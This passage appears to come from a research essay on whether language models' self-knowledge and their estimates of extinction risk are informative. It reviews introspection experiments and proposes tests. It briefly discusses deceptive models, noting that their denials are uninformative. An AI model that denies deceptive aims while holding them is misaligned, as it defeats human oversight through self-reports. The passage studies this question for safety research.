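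Some experiments suggest that models have a limited form of self-knowledge. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a model can predict its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have access to their own tendencies that outside observers lack, although this ability does not transfer easily between tasks. Šekrst describes an experiment in which the researcher Jack Lindsey altered a model's internal activity to represent a particular concept and asked whether it noticed anything. Under good conditions, the best Claude models detected the change about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

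*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) disputes what such results mean. It re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers did just as well using only the input text. In another test, models could not reliably distinguish changes to their internal states from changes to the input, so they may have been detecting an anomaly without identifying its source. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed.

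Even excellent self-knowledge would cover only a small part of the question, because the survey is about future advances in AI. A current model's knowledge of itself is little evidence about its successors, other companies' systems or how governments will respond. Detecting an altered concept is also very different from knowing what one would do with much more power.

Self-reports are least useful on the questions where they would matter most, such as whether a model is deceptive. A denial is likely from both safe and deceptive models, so its likelihood ratio is near 1. An admission of harmful aims could be more informative if unsafe models produced it more often than safe ones. But a model can also produce such an admission because the prompt invites it or because its training text contains many stories about dangerous machines.

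### Tests that could separate these explanations

Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data. Researchers could train two models on the same text, but remove every survey result and every well-known person's estimate from the second model's copy. If the second model's answers varied widely or moved far from 10%, the published numbers probably explain the usual answer. If its answers stayed near 10%, the model was doing more than copying numbers, though it could still be summarising the tone of the arguments. Training from scratch is expensive, so the first experiments would probably use small models, whose answers may differ from those of large ones.

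A cheaper version would measure how strongly a model follows a published figure. Researchers could give copies of one model extra training on invented reports of a new survey, with a median of 5% in some copies and 25% in others. If the copies then answered 9% and 17%, a 20-point difference in the survey would have produced an 8-point difference in the answers, or 40% of the change. Fresh training might have a stronger effect than text included in the model's training years earlier, so the result would only roughly indicate how much a reader should worry about double counting.

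Models could also predict the results of unpublished surveys. AI Impacts ran a survey round in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, and a model whose training data ended before publication could not have memorised them. Predicting another median of 5% for extinction would prove little, because the median was also 5% in 2022 and 2023. Questions on which researchers had changed their minds would be a better test. Success would support using a model to summarise what researchers believe, but it would not show that those beliefs are right.

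Researchers could test long-term forecasting with models whose weights are published, because these models never change. In 2030 they could put today's forecasting questions to today's models, which would know nothing of the intervening years if they had no access to search. Human forecasters can't be tested this way because they would remember those years. The Forecasting Research Institute's next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. In 2030, researchers could check whether the models that forecast best over a few months also do best over four years, though four years is short compared with the periods that most extinction forecasts cover.

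Testing the claim about self-knowledge requires a different experiment. Researchers could train copies of a model to behave more or less dangerously in simulated tasks, without using any text about AI risk, and then ask each copy the extinction question. Higher estimates from the more dangerous copies would suggest that the answers reflect something about the model itself. The researchers would also have to ask about unrelated risks, such as asteroids and volcanoes, to rule out a general shift towards gloomy answers.
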